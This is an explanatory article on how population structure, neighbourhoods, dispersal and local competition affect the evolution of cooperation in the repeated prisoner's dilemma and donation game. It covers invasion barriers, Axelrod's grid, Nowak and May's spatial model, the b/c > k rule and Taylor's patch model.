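# How neighbourhoods, groups and movement affect the evolution of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

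## The repeated prisoner's dilemma when anyone can meet anyone

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Biologists use the game to study how unrelated individuals could have evolved to help each other. In the evolutionary version, each individual follows a fixed rule (its strategy) without needing to think about the game, and strategies that earn more become more common over the generations.

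Much of the classic theory assumes a well-mixed population, in which every individual is equally likely to meet and compete with every other. Few real populations are well mixed. Territorial birds deal mostly with the birds next door, monkeys with their own troop, and people with colleagues and relatives. Theorists have studied how this affects cooperation since the 1980s and have reached conflicting results. In some models, playing with neighbours protects cooperators. In others, neighbours also compete with each other for space, which cancels the benefit. Movement between groups breaks up cooperation in some models and builds it in others. All of these results are comparisons with the well-mixed population, where a few lines of algebra are enough to work out which strategy spreads.

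### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two arrested suspects, each of whom can testify against the other. Any game counts as a prisoner's dilemma if a player's payoff is highest for defecting against a cooperator, lower for mutual cooperation, lower still for mutual defection, and lowest for cooperating with a defector.

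The simplest version is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, uses this game to compare five ways in which cooperation could evolve, repeated meetings being one of them. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns the following in one round:

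| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Player defects | b = 3 | 0 |

Defecting saves the cost of 1 in both columns. If players meet only once, cooperators in a large well-mixed population therefore die out, because they receive help as often as defectors do but only they bear the cost of giving it. As they disappear, the average payoff falls from 2 when everyone cooperates to 0 when nobody does.

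Repetition can change this, because a player can decide whether to cooperate based on what the partner did in the previous round. After each round the same two players meet again with continuation probability w, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten when w = 0.9. The number of rounds has to be uncertain. If every game lasted exactly ten rounds, a strategy that defected in the tenth would earn more than one that did not. Once everyone defected in the tenth round, a strategy that also defected in the ninth would earn more, and so on back to the first round.

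Three strategies come up again and again in this literature:

- Always defect (ALLD) means defecting in every round.
- Tit-for-tat (TFT) means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move.
- Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) means repeating the last move if it paid well (2 or 3 in the table) and switching if it paid badly (0 or −1). Players usually start by cooperating.

TFT, entered by Anatol Rapoport, became famous when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. According to the review *Game theory in biology* (2023), Rapoport and Albert Chammah had already mentioned the idea briefly in a 1965 book on students who played many rounds of the game. Biologists took up the subject after an article by Robert Trivers in 1971 and one by Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton in 1981.

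### Which strategy spreads

In these models, a strategy's payoff affects how many individuals use it later. This can happen genetically, when individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring who inherit their strategy, or culturally, when people copy others who are doing well. In a large well-mixed population, both processes can lead to the replicator equation, in which strategies spread if their payoff is higher than the population average (Hauert 2004, *Well-mixed populations*). If x is the share of a strategy, P its payoff and P̄ the average payoff, the share changes at the rate x(P − P̄).

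To apply this to TFT and ALLD we need what each earns over a whole repeated game. Two TFT players cooperate throughout and earn b − c in each of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A TFT player who meets an ALLD player loses c in the first round, after which both defect. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9:

| | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| TFT earns | (b − c)/(1 − w) = 20 | −c = −1 |
| ALLD earns | b = 3 | 0 |

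Suppose first that everybody plays TFT and a few ALLD mutants appear. Nearly every game is now against a TFT player, so only the left column counts. TFT players do better if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to wb > c, or

w > c/b.

Comparing what an ALLD player gains and loses gives the same condition. The player saves c in the first round but misses b − c in every later round, of which there are w/(1 − w) on average. With b = 3 and c = 1, the players must have more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again.

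When w > c/b, TFT is evolutionarily stable against ALLD, meaning that rare ALLD mutants cannot invade once everyone plays TFT. Nowak treats this condition as a minimum for any kind of cooperation by direct reciprocity. He argues that if TFT cannot resist ALLD, no cooperative strategy can. The condition does not guarantee cooperation, because TFT may still be open to other mutants. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) describes how cooperation tends to come and go in cycles in models with many strategies.

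If everybody plays ALLD, a single TFT player earns −1 in each game while the others earn 0 with each other, so selection removes it. Raising w does not help TFT, since it has nobody to cooperate with in the later rounds. ALLD is therefore stable too, for every value of w below 1, and the outcome depends on the starting share of TFT players. If that share is x, a TFT player earns 20x − (1 − x) on average and an ALLD player earns 3x. These payoffs are equal when x = 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. TFT dies out if it starts below this share and spreads to the whole population if it starts above it.

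For any b, c and w this invasion barrier is

x* = c(1 − w) / [w(b − c)].

It falls as games get longer. With the same b and c, it is 1/2 at w = 0.5, where games last two rounds on average, and 1/198 at w = 0.99, but it reaches zero only if the game never ends.

WSLS players face a much higher barrier than TFT players. Against ALLD, they switch between cooperation and defection after every round because they do badly either way, so the ALLD player exploits them in every second round. At w = 0.9, a WSLS player loses 5.3 per game against ALLD, compared with 1 for a TFT player, and the ALLD player earns 15.8 instead of 3. As a result, WSLS spreads only from a share above 5/9, ten times the barrier for TFT. However, WSLS recovers quickly from mistakes. If one of two WSLS players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, do badly, and return to cooperation. Two TFT players would instead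 take turns retaliating. Nowak therefore considers TFT good at starting cooperation among defectors and WSLS better at maintaining it.

### Axelrod and Hamilton's way past the barrier

The barrier of 1/18 is a serious obstacle if TFT begins as a rare mutation, because in a large population one mutant, or even a hundred, will fall far short of it. Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out in 1981 that the calculation assumes a well-mixed population, in which the share of a TFT player's games that are with other TFT players equals the share of TFT players in the population. That share of games can be far larger if the newcomers live close together or are relatives who stay together.

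Let p be the share of a TFT player's games that are with other TFT players, and let TFT players be so rare that ALLD players hardly ever meet one. ALLD players then earn 0. TFT players earn 20p − (1 − p), which is more than 0 if p is above 1/21. A family of TFT players could be one in a million of the whole population and still spread, provided they had 5 percent of their games with each other. (1/21 is a little lower than 1/18 because here the ALLD players have almost no TFT players to exploit.)

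Biologists use the term "assortment" for this tendency to meet players of one's own kind. Assortment can support cooperation without repetition, but much more of it is necessary. In a one-round donation game, cooperators who play a share p of their games with each other earn pb − c, so p must exceed c/b. Nowak derives a rule of the same form for relatives, where r is the share of an individual's games played with relatives who use the same strategy. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators must play more than a third of their games with each other. With ten rounds instead of one, this threshold falls to 1/21.

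Clustering does not help ALLD players in the same way. ALLD players clustered in a TFT population earn 0 from games with each other and 3 from games with TFT players, while the TFT majority earns 20. So a small cluster of TFT players can turn a population from defection to cooperation, but no cluster of ALLD players can turn it back. With only these two strategies, even a little structure at the start could have a large effect.

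Axelrod and Hamilton don't specify where the cluster's offspring go. They compare a TFT player's payoff with that of ALLD players in the whole population, as if a successful TFT player could replace any of them. The comparison would be different if members of a cluster competed mainly with each other.

### One mutant in a finite population

The results above are for an infinitely large population, where a strategy below its barrier always declines. In a finite population, a TFT mutant may by chance leave a few descendants early on, enough to reach the share at which selection favours TFT.

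Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), worked out when selection improves the odds of this happening. Their population has a constant size N. At each step one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the offspring replaces an individual picked at random. Fitness is 1 − s + s × payoff, where s, the intensity of selection, sets how much the game matters for reproduction. The fixation probability ρ is the chance that the descendants of one mutant take over the whole population. If f<sub>i</sub> is the fitness of a mutant when there are i mutants, and g<sub>i</sub> is the fitness of everyone else, then

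ρ = 1 / [1 + g<sub>1</sub>/f<sub>1</sub> + (g<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub>)/(f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub>) + … + (g<sub>1</sub>…g<sub>N−1</sub>)/(f<sub>1</sub>…f<sub>N−1</sub>)].

For a neutral mutant, one whose strategy makes no difference to fitness, every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Selection favours a mutant if ρ is larger than 1/N.

The exact condition is complicated, but it becomes simple under weak selection, the limit in which payoffs change reproductive success only slightly. In a large population, selection then favours a lone TFT mutant among ALLD players if the invasion barrier is below 1/3. This threshold comes from the long sum, where the ratio for one mutant appears in every term after the first, the ratio for two mutants in all but one of those, and so on, so the early stages count most. These weights fall linearly, so the weighted average share of mutants is 1/3, and TFT must have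 the higher payoff at that share. In the running example, TFT's payoff exceeds ALLD's by 18x − 1 when the share of mutants is x, which gives a lead of 5 at x = 1/3.

With N = 100 and s = 0.001, the formula gives a lone TFT player in the running example a 1.2 percent chance of taking over, compared with 1 percent for a neutral mutant. So although TFT is favoured, almost all lone TFT mutants still die out. The difference adds up over many generations with many mutants.

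Population size also matters. For a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Nowak and colleagues find that under weak selection TFT needs more than 10.5 rounds on average in a population of three, more than 6.75 in a population of four and more than 3 in a large one. In a tiny population, a TFT player helps one of its few competitors when it cooperates. At a fixed intensity of selection, very large populations are also bad for TFT, because selection has too long to act against it while it is rare. An intermediate population size is therefore best for starting cooperation.

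These results led Nowak and colleagues to define stability more strictly for finite populations. Selection must oppose the first mutant and keep its fixation probability below 1/N. In the running example, ALLD meets the first condition but, under weak selection, fails the second in any population of three or more. So the textbook statement that ALLD is always evolutionarily stable holds only for infinite populations.

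### Four thresholds

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, set out four conditions for cooperation in a large well-mixed population, each stricter than the one before. All four follow from the size of the invasion barrier. Requiring x* to be below some value m gives b/c > 1 + (1 − w)/(mw), and putting in the values 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 gives this table:

| Condition | Barrier below | b/c above | At w = 0.9 |
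|---|---|---|---|
| TFT is stable against rare ALLD players | 1 | 1/w | 1.11 |
| A lone ALLD player is at a disadvantage (ρ below 1/N) | 2/3 | (3 − w)/(2w) | 1.17 |
| TFT has the larger basin of attraction | 1/2 | (2 − w)/w | 1.22 |
| Selection favours a lone TFT player (ρ above 1/N) | 1/3 | (3 − 2w)/w | 1.33 |

TFT's basin of attraction is the range of starting shares from which it takes over. The second and fourth conditions assume weak selection.

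At w = 0.9 the thresholds are close together, and a benefit of three times the cost easily exceeds all of them. They are further apart in shorter games. At w = 0.5 they run from 2 to 4, so with b/c = 3 a TFT population could keep ALLD players out, but a lone TFT player among ALLD players would have a lower chance of taking over than a neutral mutant. At w = 0.1 they run from 10 to 28. Structure therefore has a lot of room to help cooperation when games are short, but little when they are long.

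The thresholds are also low because the contest has only two strategies and no mistakes. When other strategies that remember one round can appear, high levels of cooperation usually need b/c above two, according to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023). The paper itself finds that, even without population structure, this requirement depends on how often mutants arise. At intermediate mutation rates, cooperation does well even when b/c is only slightly above one, partly because defectors have more trouble staying dominant in a varied population and partly because a mixed community of cooperators is more resilient than a uniform one.

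### What structure can restrict

A population can depart from the well-mixed case in several ways, which need not occur together. Nowak separates two of them, each described by a network. The interaction graph shows who plays whom. The replacement graph shows who competes with whom, meaning whose offspring can fill an empty place or whose strategy a player can copy. His calculation, like many later models, assumes that the two graphs are the same. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) allows for either one graph or two.

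Suppose birds trade help only with the owners of adjoining territories, but their young settle anywhere in the forest, so the birds play locally and compete across the whole forest. Axelrod and Hamilton's calculation fits this kind of population. TFT players benefit from living together, and their young displace ALLD birds elsewhere. If the young instead settle next to their parents, as in the grid model that Axelrod published in 1984, many of them will displace other TFT players.

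A population may also restrict who can move where. Movement changes the neighbours an individual plays and competes with, and it can also change the continuation probability w. In the running example, suppose each partner moves away after a round with probability 0.2, and the two never meet again if either does. Then w drops from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. The last threshold in the table rises from 1.33 to 3.2, so with b/c = 3 selection no longer favours a lone TFT player. But movement may also be the only way for one TFT player to find another.

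Any of these restrictions can change the result. The review *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2010) says that a change of structure can even reverse which strategy wins. But "wins" can mean either that cooperation emerges among defectors (the last condition in the table) or that it is stable once it is common (the first two). A structure that improves one may harm the other. For one standard model of reproduction on a network, Ohtsuki and Nowak found that TFT needed a higher b/c than in a well-mixed population to resist ALLD, but a lower b/c for selection to favour a lone TFT player.

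## The view that playing with neighbours protects cooperation

In *The Social Structure of Cooperation*, a chapter of his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod put the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a grid and let each one play only with its neighbours. Later theorists removed repetition from the model and found that cooperators could survive on a grid even when nobody remembers earlier rounds. These results are the main support for the view that local play is enough to protect cooperation.

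### Axelrod's territories

In Axelrod's model, every player has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west. In each generation a player meets all four in the repeated game, and its score is the average of the four results. If any neighbour scored higher, the player then switches to the strategy of the most successful neighbour. Players never move, but strategies spread. This spread can represent imitation or colonisation, in which the offspring of a successful neighbour take over a territory.

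Axelrod proved that a strategy that is stable in a well-mixed population is also stable on the grid. He called a strategy stable if no single newcomer scores more against the natives than they score against each other, which is slightly less demanding than evolutionary stability. Suppose one ALLD player appears on a grid of TFT players, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9 as before. The ALLD player averages 3, and the average of each of its neighbours drops from 20 to 14.75. But each neighbour also borders a TFT player who has only TFT neighbours and still averages 20, so it copies that player and stays with TFT. The same argument works on any network in which everyone has a neighbour's neighbour who is not also a direct neighbour.

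The proof applies equally to defection. A lone TFT player on a grid of ALLD players averages −1 and disappears. But two TFT players side by side each average (20 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4.25, while an ALLD player averages at most 3, when all four neighbours play TFT. Every ALLD player next to the pair therefore switches, and TFT spreads until it covers the whole grid. In a well-mixed population of a million, TFT would need more than 1/18 of the population, or over 55,000 players, to spread.

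Axelrod's proof depends on players copying only their best neighbour. If they sometimes copied a less successful one, ALLD could spread from a low-scoring player even with a TFT player two steps away. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that TFT can be easier to invade on a network than in a well-mixed population, but their model includes this element of chance, so the finding does not contradict the proof.

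Axelrod also tried a game too short for TFT to be stable, with w = 1/3. A player earned 56 for defecting against a cooperator, 29 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, ALLD takes over a well-mixed population completely. On the grid, a single ALLD player also started an invasion, but after 19 generations islands of cooperators remained behind long, winding borders. An ALLD player with three TFT neighbours averages 46.5, more than the 43.5 that a TFT player averages with four TFT neighbours, but an ALLD player with only two TFT neighbours averages 34. ALLD therefore advances where it sticks out into TFT territory and stalls along much of the border.

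In a larger simulation, Axelrod gave each of the 63 strategies from his second tournament four places on a grid of 14 by 18, with opposite edges joined. He ran it ten times from different starting positions. Every run ended after 11 to 24 generations, once all the strategies that ever defect first had disappeared and everyone was cooperating. TFT grew from 4 players to 17 on average. Five other strategies did better. The most successful, submitted by the psychologist Rudy Nydegger, grew to 40 on average, although it had come only 31st in the tournament. It could get five of the uncooperative strategies to "apologize" for defecting, after which it earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation. Its score next to one of these was outstanding, so its other neighbours copied it. A strategy could therefore spread by doing extremely well in a few places, even if its average result was mediocre.

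These runs are weak evidence for the effect of space, because the tournament games lasted 151 rounds on average, and in games that long reciprocity also did well when every strategy played every other. Measuring the effect of neighbours alone requires removing the repetition.

### Cooperators without memory

In 1992, Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May modelled cooperation among players who interact only with their neighbours. The players have no memory. Each one either always cooperates or always defects, and plays one round with each neighbour per generation. Nowak (2006) sets out the rules in *Evolutionary Dynamics*. Two cooperators earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (for "temptation"), which is a little more than 1, and the cooperator earns nothing. Two defectors earn practically nothing from each other. Each player has eight neighbours, including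 the diagonal ones, and adds up the payoffs from all eight games. All players then update at the same moment, each adopting the strategy of whoever scored highest among itself and its neighbours. Chance plays no part after the players are first placed.

In a well-mixed population, cooperators would die out for any T above 1. On the grid, players of the two kinds do not have the same neighbours. Take a large cluster of cooperators with a straight edge, beyond which everyone defects, and let T be 1.65:

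| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the cluster | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator on the straight edge | 5 | 5 |
| Defector just across the edge | 3 | 3T = 4.95 |
| Defector further away | 0 | 0 |

Each defector just across the edge borders on cooperators who scored 5, slightly more than its own 4.95, so it becomes a cooperator. The cooperators on the edge have neighbours inside the cluster who scored 8, so they don't change. The edge therefore moves one row into the defectors' area. Cooperators spread along straight edges as long as 3T is less than 5, that is, T is below 5/3.

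By contrast, a defector at the corner of a square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T = 8.25. No cooperator can earn more than 8, so the cooperators around this corner become defectors. This happens whenever T is above 8/5. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors therefore advance at corners and retreat along straight edges. Each advance makes the border irregular, which creates new corners and edges. In Nowak's simulations on a grid of 100 by 100, clusters of cooperators kept growing, colliding and breaking up, while the share of cooperators stayed close to 30 percent from most starting positions.

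Outside this range, the outcome depends more on how the players start. When T is below 8/5, cooperators usually hold most of the grid, with lines or small blocks of defectors running through it. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T and converts all eight neighbours. The nine defectors then mostly have each other for neighbours, so the block cannot grow beyond these nine. If T is below 7/5, the block shrinks back to a single defector before growing again. When T is above 5/3, only defectors can keep expanding, although a few clusters of cooperators may survive.

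Cooperation is less likely to start from nothing. A lone cooperator earns 0 and is gone after one generation, however small the temptation T. A block of four cooperators grows if T is below 3/2, and a block of nine if it is below 5/3. A lone TFT player among ALLD players faces the same difficulty, because it too needs an initial cluster to spread.

Cooperators and defectors also coexist in other versions of the model, though the numbers differ. In Nowak and May's original model, every player also plays one game with itself, which adds 1 to a cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's. With this rule, the constantly changing mixture appears for T between 1.8 and 2. The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* rebuilds this version with T = 1.85 and 90 percent cooperators at the start, and gives a long-run share of cooperators of about 0.318. With four neighbours and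 no self-play, Nowak finds the mixture for T between 4/3 and 3/2. With six neighbours, or with players scattered at random over a plane, cooperators and defectors can still coexist, but the patterns move much less.

Nowak and May's payoffs also favour cooperators more than the donation game's do, because a cooperator loses nothing by helping a defector, rather than losing c. In the donation game, a cooperator on a straight edge earns 5(b − c) − 3c and the defector across from it earns 3b, so cooperators advance only if b/c is above 4. With b = 3 and c = 1, they earn 7 against the defectors' 9 and cannot advance. In the interactive simulations on Hauert's website, EvoLudo, cooperators likewise survive in clusters when the cost is low enough and die out when it is higher. So players without memory can sustain cooperation on a grid, but they need a higher ratio of benefit to cost than TFT players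 do in long games.

### A threshold set by the number of neighbours

Nowak and May's players always copy the best score, so a difference of 0.05 can decide whether a whole row cooperates or defects. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the opposite extreme, weak selection, where payoffs have only a small effect on fitness. Their population is a network where each individual plays one-round donation games with k neighbours. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies, and each neighbour's chance of filling the empty place with its offspring is proportional to its fitness.

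For large populations and weak selection, they found that death-birth updating favours cooperators if

b/c > k.

Selection then favours a lone cooperator among defectors and opposes a lone defector among cooperators. With two neighbours, as on a ring, our running example of b = 3 and c = 1 satisfies the condition. With four neighbours, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. Cooperation without memory is therefore easiest when everyone has few neighbours.

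The threshold depends on how individuals replace each other. If a random individual compares its own payoff with its neighbours' and may keep its strategy, b/c must exceed k + 2. At the border of a cluster, a defector tends to earn more than a cooperator, so it is less likely to switch. Under birth-death updating, selection never favours cooperators.

### How pair approximation leads to the rule

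A full description of the population would list every individual's strategy and position. Pair approximation tracks only the share of cooperators, x, and the probability, q<sub>C</sub>, that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. It ignores any further pattern. For example, it treats the strategies of a defector's neighbours as independent of each other.

Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, had already applied pair approximation to TFT and ALLD players arranged in a ring. In their simulations, TFT took over when w was above 0.6. The method predicted this accurately, whereas a calculation that ignored clustering predicted that TFT would die out at any w below 0.78.

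Ohtsuki and colleagues' argument starts with the fact that offspring settle next to their parents. This creates clusters even if payoffs have no effect on reproduction. Let q<sub>D</sub> be the probability that a defector's neighbour cooperates, and consider two events:

- A defector dies and the offspring of a cooperator fills the place. The newcomer has one cooperating neighbour for certain, its parent. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q<sub>D</sub>, because until now they were neighbours of a defector. The event adds 1 + (k − 1)q<sub>D</sub> pairs of neighbouring cooperators on average.
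- A cooperator dies and the offspring of a defector fills the place. The parent is a defector, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q<sub>C</sub>. The event removes (k − 1)q<sub>C</sub> pairs of neighbouring cooperators.

Without selection both events are equally common, so clustering stops changing when the gains equal the losses. This happens when

q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>D</sub> = 1/(k − 1).

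Weak selection makes it possible to use this result even when payoffs do matter a little. Births and deaths change the clustering at full speed, but the share of cooperators rises or falls systematically only because of the small differences in payoff. The clustering therefore settles long before x has moved much, and we can treat it as always in balance. Since the average probability that a neighbour cooperates has to equal x, the balance gives

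q<sub>C</sub> = (k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

With four neighbours, q<sub>C</sub> = (2x + 1)/3 and q<sub>D</sub> = 2x/3:

| Share of cooperators | A cooperator's neighbour cooperates | A defector's neighbour cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 93% | 60% |

Even when only one individual in a hundred cooperates, about a third of a cooperator's neighbours also cooperate. This clustering comes entirely from offspring staying near their parents. Individuals do not choose their partners or recognise one another.

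A cooperator and a defector who compete for the same empty place both had the dead individual as a neighbour, so they received the same from it. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Among these, the cooperator has (k − 1)q<sub>C</sub> cooperators on average and the defector has (k − 1)q<sub>D</sub>. Since q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>D</sub> = 1/(k − 1), the difference is exactly one. The cooperator therefore receives one extra benefit b but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its payoff exceeds the defector's by b − kc, which is positive if b/c is above k.

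Suppose that k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and 10 percent of the population cooperate, and that a defector dies. A cooperator next to the empty place has on average 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 cooperating neighbours, so it receives 6 and gives up 4, which leaves 2. A competing defector has on average 3 × 0.067 = 0.2 cooperating neighbours and receives 1, so the cooperator has the better chance of filling the place. With b = 3, the cooperator would end up with −0.4 and the defector with 0.6.

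Rare cooperators need b/c above 4 because they compete with defectors nearby. The rule for one-round games, that cooperators must play more than a share c/b of their games with each other, compared them with defectors anywhere in the population. With a third of their neighbours cooperating, that rule would give a threshold of 3. The threshold is higher here because a cooperator competing for a dead defector's place had at least that one neighbour who gave it nothing, and a defector competing for a dead cooperator's place had at least one neighbour who helped it.

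The advantage b − kc does not depend on x. Unlike TFT in a well-mixed population, cooperators under this rule have no invasion barrier: if selection favours them when they are common, it also favours them when they are rare. But the effect on a single mutant is small. For a large population, the fixation probability of a lone cooperator is roughly

1/N + s(b − kc)/2,

where s is the intensity of selection. With N = 1,000, s = 0.0001 and the payoffs above, it comes to 0.105 percent instead of the neutral 0.1 percent.

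### From an approximation to exact results

Pair approximation assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and no triangles, so two neighbours of the same individual are never neighbours of each other. Triangles are common in many real networks and in the grid with eight neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues expected the approximation's predictions to differ somewhat from simulations on networks that contain loops.

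Mathematicians have since proved the rule without the approximation. Allen and Nowak do it by tracing which individuals descend from the same ancestor without a mutation in between. Under death-birth updating, the neighbours of an empty place compete with each other, and they are two steps apart on the network. Cooperation therefore succeeds if a cooperator earns more than individuals two steps away do on average. For a population of size N, the exact condition is

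b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With four neighbours, the threshold is 4.26 in a population of 100 and 6 in a population of 20. No benefit is large enough in a population of eight, or in any other case where each individual's neighbours make up at least half the population. As the network gets denser, it becomes more like a well-mixed population, where cooperators without memory always lose. The mathematician Yu-Ting Chen showed that the condition holds for every network where all individuals have k neighbours, with or without triangles.

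In most social networks, some individuals have many more neighbours than others, so there is no single k. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews coalescent theory, the method that theorists now use for such cases. Every individual got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. If we trace the strategies of two individuals back in time, their lines move over the network until they meet in a common ancestor. The average time this takes is the pair's coalescence time. Two individuals with a short coalescence time have had little opportunity to become different, so they probably share a strategy.

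The calculation has three steps. The first is to work out which comparison of payoffs decides whether selection favours cooperators under a given way of replacing individuals. The second is to insert the game's payoffs and write down equations for the coalescence times that this comparison requires. The third is to solve these equations for a particular network. Benjamin Allen and colleagues extended the method to any population structure in 2017, and later work covers any starting arrangement of cooperators. The method has revealed effects that counting neighbours would miss. For example, joining two networks that each hinder cooperation can produce one that favours it.

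Wang and colleagues name several limits of the exact calculations. The equations get harder as the game gets more complicated, because they may require knowing when groups of three or more individuals, rather than just pairs, had a common ancestor. The exact results are therefore mostly for simple models. They also require a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population size. A network of about a thousand individuals already needs more memory than a laptop has. The largest population they found in the literature for which this had been done has about 5,000 members, whereas the same laptop can simulate a grid of 160,000.

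Weak selection is a more serious restriction when applying the theory to real populations. Wang and colleagues simulated a 100 by 100 grid with death-birth updating and payoffs like Nowak and May's, with T = 1.7. Under weak selection, the population drifted almost at random until one strategy took over. When they made selection ten times stronger, cooperators and defectors coexisted in a shifting pattern that the exact theory does not describe.

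The b/c > k rule and Nowak and May's model both show that local play can support cooperation without memory, but the rule does not explain the patterns on Nowak and May's grid. In the donation game with eight neighbours, cooperators advance along straight edges once b/c exceeds 4 if players copy their best-scoring neighbour, while death-birth updating with weak selection requires b/c above 8. Both are high compared with the threshold for repeated play in a well-mixed population, where selection favours even a lone TFT player once b/c exceeds 1.33 if w = 0.9.

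## The view that local competition cancels the gain

When offspring settle near their parents, a cooperator has other cooperators as neighbours, but it also competes with them. If a bird helps its neighbour raise an extra chick and the chick needs a territory nearby, the chick may take one that would have gone to the helper's own young or those of another cooperator. Two 1992 papers in *Evolutionary Ecology* argued that such competition cancels the advantage of having similar neighbours.

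One of them, by David Sloan Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin, described a computer simulation of females that bred on a grid, interacted with their neighbours and had offspring that settled close by. Neighbours became close relatives, as expected. But the extra offspring from patches of altruists could not reach the rest of the grid, and selfish individuals from neighbouring patches invaded easily. The other paper, Taylor's (1992) *Altruism in viscous populations*, proved mathematically that helping spreads under the same condition whether offspring stay at home or scatter: the helper herself has to gain more than she loses.

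### Taylor's patches

Taylor's population consists of infinitely many patches, each with room for N breeding females. In the simplest version they reproduce without sex, and every generation goes through the same steps:

1. A helper gives up c offspring, and the females on her patch have b more between them. The helper gets an equal share of these herself.
2. All females reproduce and die.
3. Each daughter stays on the patch with probability v. Otherwise she moves to a distant patch where she has no relatives.
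4. The daughters on each patch, natives and immigrants alike, compete for its N places.

Taylor works out whether helping spreads by counting all the offspring that one act of help adds or removes, each weighted by its relatedness to the helper. Relatedness is 1 for the helper's daughters, who are copies of her, and 0 for strangers. Biologists call this weighted count the effect on the helper's inclusive fitness, a concept Hamilton introduced in 1964.

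Let R be the average relatedness between two offspring born on the same patch. With probability 1/N they have the same mother. If not, both mothers were born on the patch with probability v², and in that case the mothers' own relatedness was R on average. So R = 1/N + v²R(N − 1)/N. With four females on each patch and v = 0.8, R is 0.481. One act of help with b = 3 and c = 1 then has these effects:

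| Offspring affected | Number | Average relatedness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper's own, never born | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Extra offspring on the patch | 3 | 0.481 | 1.442 |
| Competitors who lose a place | −1.6 | 0.385 | −0.615 |
| Total | | | −0.173 |

The last row follows from the first two. The patch has two more offspring than before, and 80 percent of them stay and take another individual's place. The displaced individuals are natives in 80 percent of cases, so their average relatedness to the helper is 0.8 × 0.481. Without this row, the total would be positive and helping would spread.

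For any patch size and any rate of dispersal, the total equals

(1 − v²R)(b/N − c).

The first factor is always positive, so only the second determines whether helping spreads. The second contains only the helper's own share of the benefit and her cost. Limited dispersal slows selection but doesn't change its direction.

The cancellation is easier to see in the donation game, where the helper gets no share of the benefit. A neighbour's daughter has relatedness v²R to the helper, because the two mothers are relatives only if both were born on the patch. An extra daughter stays with probability v and displaces a native with probability v, and that native has relatedness R, so the expected loss is also v²R. The gain from each extra daughter therefore equals the expected loss, so b cancels out and only the cost remains.

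Taylor assumes that selection is weak, that all adults die after breeding once, that help changes the number of offspring, that every patch has a fixed number of places, and that daughters leave at the same rate however crowded the patch is. The result also holds for sexual species, including those like bees and ants in which males develop from unfertilised eggs. *Altruism in viscous populations* covers only patches, but *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* reaches the same result for any population structure when all adults die at once. But Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, found that the two effects do not cancel exactly even on patches like Taylor's.

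### Who competes with whom on a ring

A similar cancellation explains why birth-death updating never favours cooperation in one-round donation games, while death-birth updating does if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours. Take a ring on which each player has two neighbours, and a cluster of at least three cooperators surrounded by defectors. Near the border, the payoffs are:

| Player | Payoff | With b = 3, c = 1 |
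|---|---|---|
| Defector one place away from the border | 0 | 0 |
| Defector at the border | b | 3 |
| Cooperator at the border | b − 2c | 1 |
| Cooperator one place inside the cluster | 2b − 2c | 4 |

Under birth-death updating, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The border moves only if one of the two players beside it replaces the other. The defector there earns 2c more than the cooperator, whatever the benefit, so the cluster tends to shrink. Cooperators inside the cluster earn the most, but their offspring can replace only other cooperators.

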